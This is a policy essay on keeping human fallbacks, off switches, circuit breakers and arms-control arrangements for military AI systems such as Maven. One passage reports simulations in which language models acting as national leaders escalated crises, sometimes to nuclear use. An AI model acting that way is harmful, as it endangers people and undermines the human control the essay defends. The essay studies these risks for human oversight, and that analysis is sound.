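The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves more of the detail to the department. Liang judged in the summer that the Senate's rules faced an uncertain path through Congress. The bill requires the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the mechanisms work, but the department had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

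### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main policy on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional articles. The wider British framework refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". These phrases describe what people should do while the system is running. Officers in a British headquarters could see clearly what the AI was doing and have plenty of authority over it, yet none of them might be able to do its work if it were switched off.

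NATO adopted its AI principles in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase that closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principles. NATO also adopted the American principle of governability, which includes a disengagement requirement that is not limited to weapons. This requirement has mattered more since NATO's own version of Maven became fully operational in June 2026. But this principle, too, goes no further than deactivation. An alliance also faces the problem that a member could switch off its own system and still receive target lists produced by an ally's AI.

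China's military publishes far less of its doctrine than the Pentagon does, so any comparison is lopsided. In the Fudan commentary, an academic writes about American policy and notes that the question of where to draw boundaries becomes more prominent as the United States deploys AI faster. This reveals little about what a Chinese commander must do when software fails. In treaty talks, Chinese diplomats have described weapons that nobody can terminate as especially objectionable, which amounts to support for an off switch on weapons. It is unknown whether Chinese headquarters could work without their AI, which makes it harder for a rival to judge whether China would pause in a crisis.

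### What armies already require when communications fail

Military doctrine on lost communications requires units to have backups planned, not just a way to switch a system off. American soldiers plan their communications using a scheme called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). A battalion might normally use a satellite link, then a long-range radio if the link fails, a commercial phone if the radio fails, and a messenger in a vehicle if nothing else works. Everyone learns the order in advance, so a unit that loses contact knows which method to try next.

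Army command posts have traditionally prepared for screen failures in a similar way. Staff keep a paper map under clear plastic, mark units on it in grease pencil, and update it from voice reports. If they lose the digital map, they still know roughly where everybody is.

A headquarters could apply the same scheme to AI:

| Step | What the headquarters uses | Which act this is |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The usual model | None |
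| Alternate | A second model, already installed and approved | Replacement |
| Contingency | The shared map with the AI's labels off, and analysts on the urgent cases | Reversion for part of the work |
| Emergency | A paper map and voice reports | Full reversion |

A pause could come before any of these steps, while the staff decide how far down the list they need to go.

A faulty AI model is harder to notice than a broken radio, because the radio goes silent while the model may go on producing confident labels that look correct. A plan for AI therefore has to specify what evidence triggers the switch to a backup, for example two confirmed errors of the same kind in one day. Without a trigger, officers would probably stay with the primary system for as long as it produced any output.

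The other difference is how much of the work the fallback can do. A radio operator who needs 30 seconds to read out one target can pass on 340 targets by voice in a little under three hours, which is slow but bearable. But PACE does not help anyone find those targets without AI, because it was meant for moving information that somebody already has.

Older doctrine also deals with this partly by reducing the work headquarters has to do. Under what the Army calls mission command, subordinates learn the purpose of an operation and act on their own judgement if they lose contact. A company commander who can see an enemy launcher doesn't need headquarters to find it. This would help a ground force whose central software was off. It would have helped much less in the air campaign against Iran, where no American companies were on the ground to see the targets and pilots depended on what headquarters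 gave them.

Such rules show that armies know how to require a fallback and to specify the order in which people should try each method. They developed this practice because radios fail often and an enemy can jam them at will. AI tools have mostly worked, or at least appeared to, so commanders have had less reason to plan for their loss.

### Lighter or stricter rules

The best argument for lighter rules is that delays lead to deaths. Suppose a tool for spotting incoming drones would save two soldiers a week, and a review holds it up for 26 weeks. The delay leads to 52 deaths. If the review has a 10 percent chance of catching a fault that would have killed 200 people, it prevents 20 deaths on average, fewer than the delay causes. The review saves lives overall only if that chance is above 26 percent. These numbers are invented, but a reviewer who counts only the accidents prevented will always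 favour more review, and Memorandum 11 is right that some barriers to rapid deployment are unnecessary.

Supporters of lighter rules also point to rivals. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Schogol of the news site Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace humans with AI. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. But a rival building such a weapon gives the United States no particular reason to run a headquarters without a fallback. If anything, a capable enemy is a reason to keep one, because that enemy should be expected to attack the headquarters' software.

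There is also a case for leaving the rules vague. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The right fallback also depends on the system. Transcom can do without its daily summary for a week, but a missile warning centre can't do without warning for ten minutes, so a single standard would be too strict for one or too weak for the other.

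Advocates of stricter rules respond that speed creates dangers. The Nation predicts flawed weapons, high prices, less accountability and a faster arms race. DiNapoli argues for a firm requirement of meaningful human control. The case against speed is strongest where mistakes are hard to see and undo, such as errors in a target list that allies have copied. It is weaker as a general forecast because nobody has shown how many of the errors in Iran a slower approval process would have prevented.

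Both camps argue mostly about whether a person approves each strike and how long officials should test a system before using it. Even if either side got everything it wanted, a headquarters could still be left with 20 analysts and no way to work by hand. A fallback requirement is a separate question, and the argument about delay barely applies to it, because the Pentagon could install the software tomorrow and keep some of the analysts it would otherwise have moved elsewhere. In the earlier example, 80 extra posts raised the fallback share from 0.1 to 0.5. Those posts cost money every year, but they don't delay any soldier's access to the tool.

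The claim that commanders remain responsible is also a better argument for such a rule than against it. A commander can be held responsible for keeping a doubtful system running only if there was an alternative. Usually, planners removed that alternative years earlier by cutting the posts, and no current rule holds them responsible for doing so.

Congress could close much of this gap with the categories it already has. For any AI capability whose failure would severely affect the mission, it could require the command to report how much of the work its staff can do with the AI off, and for how long. The figures could stay secret where they would help an enemy. A command whose staff could do only a tenth of the work without the AI could go on using it, but a president who wanted it switched off in a crisis would know in advance how much work the command could still do, and for how long.

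## How to build and test a fallback

A command can't report how much it could do with the AI off until it has prepared and tested another way of working. A working fallback has six parts: a trigger for stopping use of the AI, a named person with authority to act on it, a reduced task list, trained people, data they can read without the AI, and a procedure for restarting. Even skilled analysts can't take over if nobody tells them to start or if they can't open the files.

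### From the first doubt to the restart

Partial failures are the hardest case for a trigger. In May 2026 the US Army used a dozen high-powered jammers on its own 4th Infantry Division, which was testing a new command network. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* reports that the mock enemy was most effective when it only partly jammed the division. The soldiers assumed that their equipment was malfunctioning, tried to fix it, and at first didn't use their sensing gear. They would probably have suspected jamming sooner if the network had failed completely.

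A headquarters could guard against this by testing its image-recognition model every day. Suppose the staff slip 20 images with known answers into the daily feed, and the model normally gets 5 percent of such images wrong, or about one a day. If the staff stop using the model whenever it gets four or more of these images wrong in a day, they will stop a model with a normal error rate by chance about once every two months. They will stop a model whose error rate has risen to 25 percent on the first day about three times in four. The staff would have to keep changing the images, because a test that uses only last year's launchers won't reveal that the model mistakes this year's decoys for real launchers.

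The Army hopes that algorithms inside the new network will show soldiers whether they are facing jamming or an ordinary fault. That would help, but a check that runs inside a suspect system may fail along with it. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that the mechanism that permits an AI system to act should sit outside the model, where an enemy who has fooled the model can't reach it. The trigger for the fallback should also sit outside the model.

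Somebody then has to act on it. Mark Hagerott, a former US Navy officer, served on a ship with Aegis, an automated defence system that can take control of the ship's weapons. In Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, Hagerott recalls that he saw the computer act independently and turned a key that cut off its firing signal. A headquarters needs an equally simple arrangement, with a named person on every shift who can order the stop and a technician who will carry it out. For targeting, it makes sense to let a fairly junior officer stop the AI and to require a senior one to restart it, since a needless stop loses only a few hours of output. A needless stop in missile warning could be disastrous, so that decision should belong to someone more senior, as long as the staff can reach that person within a minute or two.

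Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division worked out part of a task list in an exercise in April 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach*, Bell's staff used language models to analyse the mission, write orders faster and look for holes in plans. The staff drafted the plans themselves, because Bell thinks such models understand three-dimensional space poorly, so they still practise planning. But one of the brigade's bots also processed about 25,000 battlefield reports, which would take a person 417 hours to read at a minute each. Without the bot, the staff would have to leave most of them unread. A task list should settle in advance which ones to read, for example only those about ground the brigade will cross in the next 24 hours.

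The data have to be in a form that people can use, as they were for the officials who went back to Excel after the ban on Claude. Analysts need raw images without the model's labels, filed by place and time. Otherwise an analyst may spend the whole shift looking for one road among 179 sources.

Restarting a system can also do damage. NORAD caused its second false alarm of June 1980 by running the faulty system again while the other command posts were still connected to it. A headquarters should first run a repaired model in isolation, on items that staff have already handled by hand. If its results differ from theirs on 60 out of 400 items, somebody should review those 60 before the model starts on the backlog. Staff should also check what the model produced before they stopped it, since a mistake, such as a grain depot on the target list, may have been there for days.

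### What each design covers

Headquarters can choose between several kinds of fallback, and most would need more than one.

| Design | Supplier lost | Faulty model | Corrupted data | Network lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI supplier | Covered | Covered only if the second model doesn't share the fault | Not covered | Not covered |
| Simpler non-AI program | Covered | Covered | Errors may be easier to spot | Covered if it runs on local computers |
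| Manual work | Covered | Covered | Covered if people have another source | Covered for a small part of the work |
| Automatic limits | Not covered | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Not covered |

The Pentagon has invested most visibly in extra suppliers. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that on 1 May 2026 it went from one approved AI company on its most highly classified networks to eight. This is a good safeguard against losing a supplier. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon hasn't added the staff or facilities to evaluate eight companies' models, and a command may not be able to rely on a model that nobody has tested on its own work.

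A second model is also a weaker protection against mistakes than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. A military that chooses two highly accurate models will therefore tend to get two that make similar mistakes.

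Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models check the same claims and each accepts 20 percent of the false ones, such as "this grain depot is an ammunition store". If their errors were independent, the second model would reject 80 of every 100 false claims that the first accepted. In one test based on the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With those correlations, the second model would reject only 51 and 59 of the 100, respectively. Reducing both models' error rates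 from 20 to 15 percent would do more to reduce the number of false claims that both accept than using models from different families. In the actual data, mixing families hardly helped. Both models in a mixed pair accepted 8.9 percent of false claims by either of two methods, compared with 9.8 percent by one method and 8.4 percent by the other for pairs from the same family.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that their majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on the same 17. A second model's confidence is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found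 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models confidently make some of the same mistakes.

These experiments used written questions, so their figures don't apply to satellite images, but they suggest how to choose a second model. Chen found that the gains come from models that fail on different questions, so the best second model may be one that ranks lower overall but makes unusual mistakes.

A simpler program makes very different mistakes from an AI model. Maven automates work that Army staff used to do on older software such as the Command Post Computing Environment, according to a U.S. Army article, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. An older map program like this can't find a hidden launcher, but if the Army keeps it installed, it can still show the positions that units report. Hagerott describes a naval equivalent, the "Get-Home Box", which could bring a ship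 home but couldn't help it fight. It bypassed the advanced electronics and let sailors control the steering and auxiliary propulsion with basic electrical signals.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority already asks for something similar in aircraft. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), it expects evidence that AI affecting flight or propulsion is reliable and robust, "including fail-safe modes". In a headquarters, the main danger to a simple backup is neglect. The Army has been developing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators. If the Army doesn't also keep teaching the older program, nobody will know how to use it in a few years.

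Manual work protects against the widest range of failures but gets the least done. Defense Daily's *Army Worked With ‘In-House’ AI Tools At European Exercise* reports that the Army used AI and automation to process thousands of targets a day at an exercise in Europe in early 2026, and that it described the data as "beyond the human scope". People could take over from such a system only if they processed far fewer targets.

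### Circuit breakers

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes, wiping out about $1 trillion in value, as trading algorithms reacted to one another's sales. Stock exchanges already had "circuit breakers", rules that stop all trading when the main indices move too fast, and they then added similar rules for individual shares. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes circuit breakers for military AI. The paper suggests measuring escalation by factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too quickly, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action but leave surveillance running.

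The paper concedes that an exchange can stop every trader at once, while nobody has that power in a war. A single headquarters could still put a circuit breaker on its own software. The software might, for instance, stop accepting new targets after 500 in a day until an officer had examined a sample. This would catch a fault that floods the list with false targets, but not one that mislabels two depots a week.

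Oktenli proposes a limit that depends on what is at stake. The software could collect more sensor data freely, but it would have to wait for a person's approval before a strike that might cause irreversible harm, and it would abort if approval didn't come in time. Oktenli also warns that a series of steps can do harm even when each looks harmless, which is a reason to limit the total as well.

Either kind of limit triggers the pause and stops the software, but someone still has to do its work afterwards.

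An enemy could also trip the breaker deliberately. If a headquarters normally receives 340 targets a day and its breaker trips at 500, an enemy could set out 200 inflatable decoy launchers to trip it, then attack during the halt. This raises q in the pausing rule, the chance of an attack during the pause, because the enemy chooses when the pause begins. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, compares such an opponent to a chess master who is ahead and willing to trade queens. An army that has prepared to fight without electronics may be glad to see both sides lose them. An enemy could also keep its attack just below the limit, and the three authors accept that this might favour aggressors.

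Keeping the limit secret and changing it often would help. So would halting only the affected application, because an enemy who provoked the halt would then disable just that one. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes an Army test at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026 in which monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

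### Eighty people

The headquarters in the earlier example has 1,000 items a day to process, and a trained person can handle 5 by hand. With 80 trained people it could handle 400, so the fallback share f is 0.4. In the earlier illustration, pausing became worthwhile at 0.375, which would take 75 people here, so the headquarters has only five to spare. If a tenth of the staff are ill or on leave, the other 72 handle 360 items and f drops to 0.36, below that threshold.

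The calculation holds only if protection rises in proportion to the number of items handled. That may be roughly true of routine supply requests, but it is wrong for watching a border, because an enemy who discovers that staff are watching 40 percent of the roads will use one of the others.

It also matters whether people do the most important items first, because a few items usually provide far more protection than the rest. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 items provide 70 percent of the protection. Eighty people who do those 200 and then another 200 would preserve about 78 percent of it. On the same figures, 22 people working on the right items, plus two to sort them, would be enough to clear the threshold, so a good priority list could be worth more than 50 analysts.

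Recognising the right 200 items without the AI is the difficult part. If each item takes three minutes to sort instead of one, sorting occupies about seven people. If those seven sort no better than chance, the other 73 preserve only 36.5 percent of the protection, and the headquarters would have done better to keep the AI on.

A normal cell has 20 people, so this fallback needs 60 more. At an assumed $150,000 each per year, they would cost one headquarters $9 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of Maven itself. Several headquarters could share the 60 to save money, but a serious fault in Maven might mean they all need the same people on the same day. A better way to offset the cost would be to give the 60 useful work that keeps them in practice, such as checking a sample of the AI's labels every day. Their checks would also provide the evidence for the trigger.

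### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy has tried to bring back celestial navigation, the manual skill of working out a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun or stars with a sextant. It stopped teaching the skill to officer trainees at civilian universities in 2000 and at the Naval Academy in 2006, because satellite navigation (GPS) was so much better. "The problem is, there's no backup," an officer later explained in Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*. The Navy restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011. The Academy followed in 2015 on the orders of the head of the Navy, according to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015).

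The Academy's revival was modest. Students got three hours of theory within a broader navigation course, and Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, complained that this left out the core of the work. Nearly 600 also had some exposure to the method on summer training voyages. Few could have navigated a ship if its GPS receiver had failed. But the Navy still had a textbook, and officers and sailing crews who knew the method, whereas after another 20 years it might have had to start from nothing.

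A skilled navigator can fix a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, while GPS is accurate to within feet, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). The navigator's fix can replace GPS for nearly the whole job in mid-ocean, but it is almost useless in a narrow channel. A headquarters' fallback share may likewise be high for one task and close to zero for the next.

### Maersk without computers

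In late June 2017 the malware NotPetya disabled the computers of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, forcing it back to manual work without warning. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the next year that the company had gone ten days without IT while it installed 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Volume fell by only 20 percent, and staff handled the remaining 80 percent by hand, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*.

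Figures from 2017 roughly support this. Maersk's chief executive estimated that the company lost 70,000 forty-foot containers of business in the first two weeks of July, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Posts Surprise Loss, Warns of Cyberattack Impact*. Its shipping line had carried 2.7 million in the previous quarter, or about 415,000 every two weeks, so it lost about 17 percent of its usual volume. Business took two weeks to return to normal, slightly longer than the ten days of reinstallation. The final cost was $250 million to $300 million, according to a Maersk statement published by CILT(UK), a transport institute.

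A fallback share of 0.8 would be very good for any headquarters, but Maersk's 0.8 is an average that includes a much worse start. The affected terminals moved no cargo for up to two days, and the company's Los Angeles terminal stayed closed from 27 June to 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017). Staff improvised with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes. Those terminals would have had a fallback share of zero in a two-day military crisis.

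The 80 percent probably also overstates what people did by hand, because the ships sailed normally throughout, some of the cargo was presumably booked or on board already, and the computers were gradually coming back. Maersk also had help from its customers, which a military could not expect from an enemy. Military staff would also have to do work that Maersk's did not, such as interpreting a blurred shape in a radar image before it can be treated as a target. Snabe doubted that even Maersk could do it again. He said "human resilience" would no longer be enough once all the documents were digital and the ships autonomous.

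### A drill worth running

Recent exercises have tested armies without their networks more often than without their AI. No published account from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe an exercise that withdrew AI from a headquarters and measured what the staff could still do, though classified accounts may exist. The closest published cases involve jamming. In Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026), current and former officers said that brigades visiting the Army's National Training Center in California often lack the mental flexibility to fight on with backup systems. Bell said after the April exercise that soldiers "still have to be able to fight without" the technology, but the published account doesn't describe the brigade trying to fight with the AI off. The July test at Fort Irwin lasted ten days and involved some 10,000 people and 90 technologies, according to Military Times (2026).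 An event of that size should have room for a three-day test of a headquarters with its AI off.

A useful drill would come without warning, because staff who know the date will print maps, clear the backlog and call in their best analysts. In some drills, the organisers shouldn't announce that the AI is off. They could instead corrupt a few of its labels and time how long the staff take to notice, which would test the trigger as well as the people.

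The drill should also last long enough for a backlog to form. Six hours would be too short, because a headquarters with a day's reserve of checked targets will look fine for most of the first day. If it receives 1,000 items a day and handles 400, it will have 1,800 waiting after three days, and tired people will be deciding which to abandon.

The most important measures are the time to revert and the error rate. If 80 people take six hours to start working by hand, they produce nothing for a quarter of the first day, and f for that day is 0.3 instead of 0.4. To stay above 0.375, they would have to reach full speed within an hour and a half. Errors also reduce f. If the staff handle 400 items but get 100 wrong, they have usefully handled 300, before counting the harm from the mistakes.

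To measure errors, the organisers could mix items with known answers into the drill and keep the AI running on the same data in another room, where a small team could also call off the drill if a real threat appeared. The organisers need a fair number of known items, because a staff with a 5 percent error rate will typically make two or three mistakes in 50 items, and a staff with a 10 percent rate could make as few by chance. With 400 items, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, which are hard to confuse.

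A good test result soon goes out of date. Staff move to other posts, and the Pentagon's strategy calls for adopting new models within 30 days of their release, so a headquarters that passed in the spring may have different people and software by the autumn.

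## Arms-control proposals for keeping people able to take over

A headquarters that passes such a test knows, for at least a few months, that it can work without its AI. Its rivals don't know this, and a government's willingness to pause in a crisis depends partly on whether it expects the other side to pause too. International agreements might help. Governments have adopted several texts on military AI since 2023, but these mostly concern human control of the AI, and none obliges a state to keep people who can do the work without it.

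### What states have accepted

The US State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and released the final version that November. It has no legal force. Forty-seven states soon endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, but China and Russia did not.

The declaration's final text weakened the draft's call for an off switch. The February draft, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces, called on states to design military AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that misbehave. The final text calls for "appropriate safeguards" against failures and mentions disengaging a system only as an example, so a state could endorse the text and choose some other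 safeguard. The declaration covers software like Maven because its definition of AI includes programs that generate recommendations. It also calls on states to train users to resist automation bias. Such training would help an analyst doubt a yellow box, but the analyst would still need practice reading the image without one.

The original draft also had a nuclear clause. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He says the clause called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, and that the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had used the same words in a 2022 UN working paper, without mentioning AI.

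The United States and China agreed on something narrower on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement isn't binding, has no means of enforcement, and covers only the final decision. If a warning model falsely reported an attack and a president chose to retaliate, the decision would still comply with the statement because a human had made it. Shanahan worries about this kind of indirect influence, and names Maven's image-recognition models among the systems that could shape a nuclear decision without the leaders knowing it.

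The UN General Assembly, which can recommend action but not compel it, passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024 (UNODA, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*). A year later it adopted a follow-up, which 166 states had supported and five had opposed in committee (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). That resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend and that Russia rejected any binding measure. Proposals ranged from a legal ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary exchange of information, and participants agreed mainly on the need for further talks.

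The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, "demands" human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, which goes further than the American–Chinese statement. However, an officer who watches a screen but can't check what it shows might count as oversight. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-weapon states either opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained.

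The resolution cites the American–Chinese statement and a similar British and French one, so three of the governments that voted against it rejected a text that notes their own commitments. They may accept the principle but object to UN supervision. The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish their policies and report on how they carry them out.

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its outcome document on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan. More than 60 countries had endorsed the previous summit's document, and the new one was the first that neither the United States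 nor China supported, as RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, points out.

REAIM's non-binding document has the clearest wording on headquarters software. It states that decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement should take account of training and fatigue. It also invites states to consider "crisis-communication arrangements". It has no clause on switching a system off, which makes it weaker on that point than the 2023 declaration.

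The oldest talks, on autonomous weapons, take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a decision. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the November 2026 conference to open negotiations on a rulebook. After a week, on 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be binding.

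| Text | Who accepted it | Legal force | What people must control | Duty to keep a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 47 states by late 2023, including the US | None | Military AI in general | None |
| US–Chinese statement, November 2024 | The two presidents | None | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states | Recommendation | The nuclear command system | None |
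| REAIM outcome, February 2026 | 45 states | None | Judgements that AI supports | None, though it asks for training |
| Geneva talks, November 2026 | States in the convention, by consensus | Agreement to keep talking | Autonomous weapons, on terms still to negotiate | None so far |

Even a strong treaty from Geneva might not address the problem if, like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, it left out software that only recommends targets. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose rules based on how a system behaves. The rules would cover any system that depends on machine learning and helps, with some autonomy, to decide or advise on lethal force, even if a person approves each strike. They count Maven among such systems. That scope would at least let negotiators discuss what happens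 when a headquarters switches its software off.

### A duty to keep trained people

The most direct remedy would be a clause requiring each state to keep enough trained people, and procedures that don't use AI, to keep a specified task going for a set time. For missile warning, the clause might require every shift to include officers who can read the satellite and radar data themselves, and require those officers to practice working with the AI off for 24 hours once a year.

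A duty to keep people able to take over would be easier to agree on if it covered missile warning, communication with nuclear forces and the recall of drones than if it covered all the tasks Maven is used for. Two rivals can both gain if each is able to recognise a false alarm without software, but neither has much reason to help the other find bombing targets by hand.

A single required fallback share would also work badly, because different tasks need very different shares. Counting staff is simpler, but a government could keep 80 analysts on the payroll and never let them practise. The drill is therefore the essential part of the duty, and the headcount is mostly evidence that the state could hold one.

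### Warnings, hotlines and incident agreements

Governments already have a model for notification. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed "signs of interference" that could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could cover AI failures that have visible effects.

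Suppose a government's software misreads a neighbour's exercise as an attack and sends 50 drones towards the border. The government calls the neighbour to say that the software made a mistake, that it has switched the software off, and that the drones will turn back within ten minutes. The neighbour can check on radar that the drones turn back. The government reveals very little by calling, because the neighbour has already seen the drones.

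Announcing that a military AI system is off is riskier when the other side has not noticed a problem. A government that admits its missile-warning software will be down for six hours tells an enemy when to attack. Announcing a pause in targeting software is less risky and may calm the enemy. A sensible agreement would require governments to give notice of errors the other side can see, allow them to announce targeting pauses, and let each government decide whether to disclose faults in its warning systems.

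A notice is useful only if it reaches the operators on duty. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crews.

Hotlines have a similar weakness, because they work only if the other side answers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. AI could also make calls harder to trust. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fabricate audio or video of leaders in a crisis, so an officer who hears a familiar voice announce a pause may wonder whether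 it is real. To verify a caller, the two sides would need codes, or officers who know each other well enough to ask an unexpected question.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 shows that rivals can regulate behaviour without counting weapons or sending inspectors. The American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, adopted common signals, and met every year to review complaints. Armed forces could similarly agree that a person will directly control any drone that comes within a set distance of the other side's ships. They could also meet every year to compare cases in which software behaved unexpectedly. Such an agreement would make some errors less alarming, but it would not help a headquarters that no longer has the analysts to take over from its software.

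### Pausing together

A joint pause is the most ambitious proposal. In the game where two states have the same doubts, a state without a fallback should pause only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will pause too. An agreement could provide that confidence, but the parties might be reluctant to start with a full-day pause.

Both governments could begin with a one-hour pause, accepting no new targets from software between noon and one o'clock. They could then compare what they had observed and try three hours the next day. With the earlier illustrative numbers, the expected damage from a one-hour pause without a fallback is about 0.35 units, compared with 8 for a full day. A state that cheated on the first day would gain very little and lose the chance of a longer pause.

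The parties should agree in advance that a pause will expire automatically after a set time, such as an hour, so that restarting the software is routine. Otherwise, the first government to restart will seem to be preparing an attack. The agreement should also leave missile warning running on both sides, unless the suspected fault is there, so that neither has to trust the other not to attack during the pause.

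### Why a state might want its rivals to keep human control

Schelling's argument that a state can gain when its opponent feels secure also applies to these proposals. If a rival's software wrongly detects an attack, the rival could retaliate against a state that never attacked. That state therefore has good reason to want someone in the rival's headquarters to be able to check the raw data and stop the retaliation.

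Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe experiments with language models in simulated crises. Five models playing national leaders all escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the simulations let a model make all the decisions, whereas a headquarters might use one to sort reports. Still, the results suggest that a government shouldn't assume its rival's software will be cautious.

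War planners who expect to fight may want the enemy to depend on a fragile system, since cutting one network could then paralyse its forces. This wish is rational for ordinary targeting, and it is an obstacle to agreement. It is far less rational for nuclear command, because a paralysed nuclear power might assume the worst and launch. In practice, conventional and nuclear systems are hard to separate. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, and that many conventional systems feed into them or could do so. An attack on conventional software might therefore leave the people who control nuclear weapons unable to see what is happening.

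### What an inspector could check

Nuclear arms control could rely on physical evidence. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has nothing comparable, and that methods for examining the inside of a model don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

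A joint pause would be hard to verify. Suppose an inspector watches a technician stop an image-recognition model in a server room. The inspector still has to confirm that the headquarters was using this model and that no copy is running elsewhere, which is difficult because such a model can fit on a memory card. The technician could also restart the model after the inspector leaves. An inspector could stay for the whole pause to check that a cable stays disconnected, but few governments would let a rival's officer sit inside a working headquarters in a crisis, and the model could still run in a second data centre.

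Governments would probably have to rely on indirect signs. A government might think there is a 50 percent chance that its rival has paused its targeting software, then notice that the rival is flying fewer strike missions and that voice traffic between its command posts has risen. If these signs would appear 80 percent of the time after a real pause and 30 percent of the time without one, the chance of a pause rises to about 73 percent, just above the two-thirds that a state without a fallback needs before pausing its own software. But if the rival has learned to fake the signs, and they appear half the time without a pause, the chance rises only to about 62 percent, and both governments would keep their software running.

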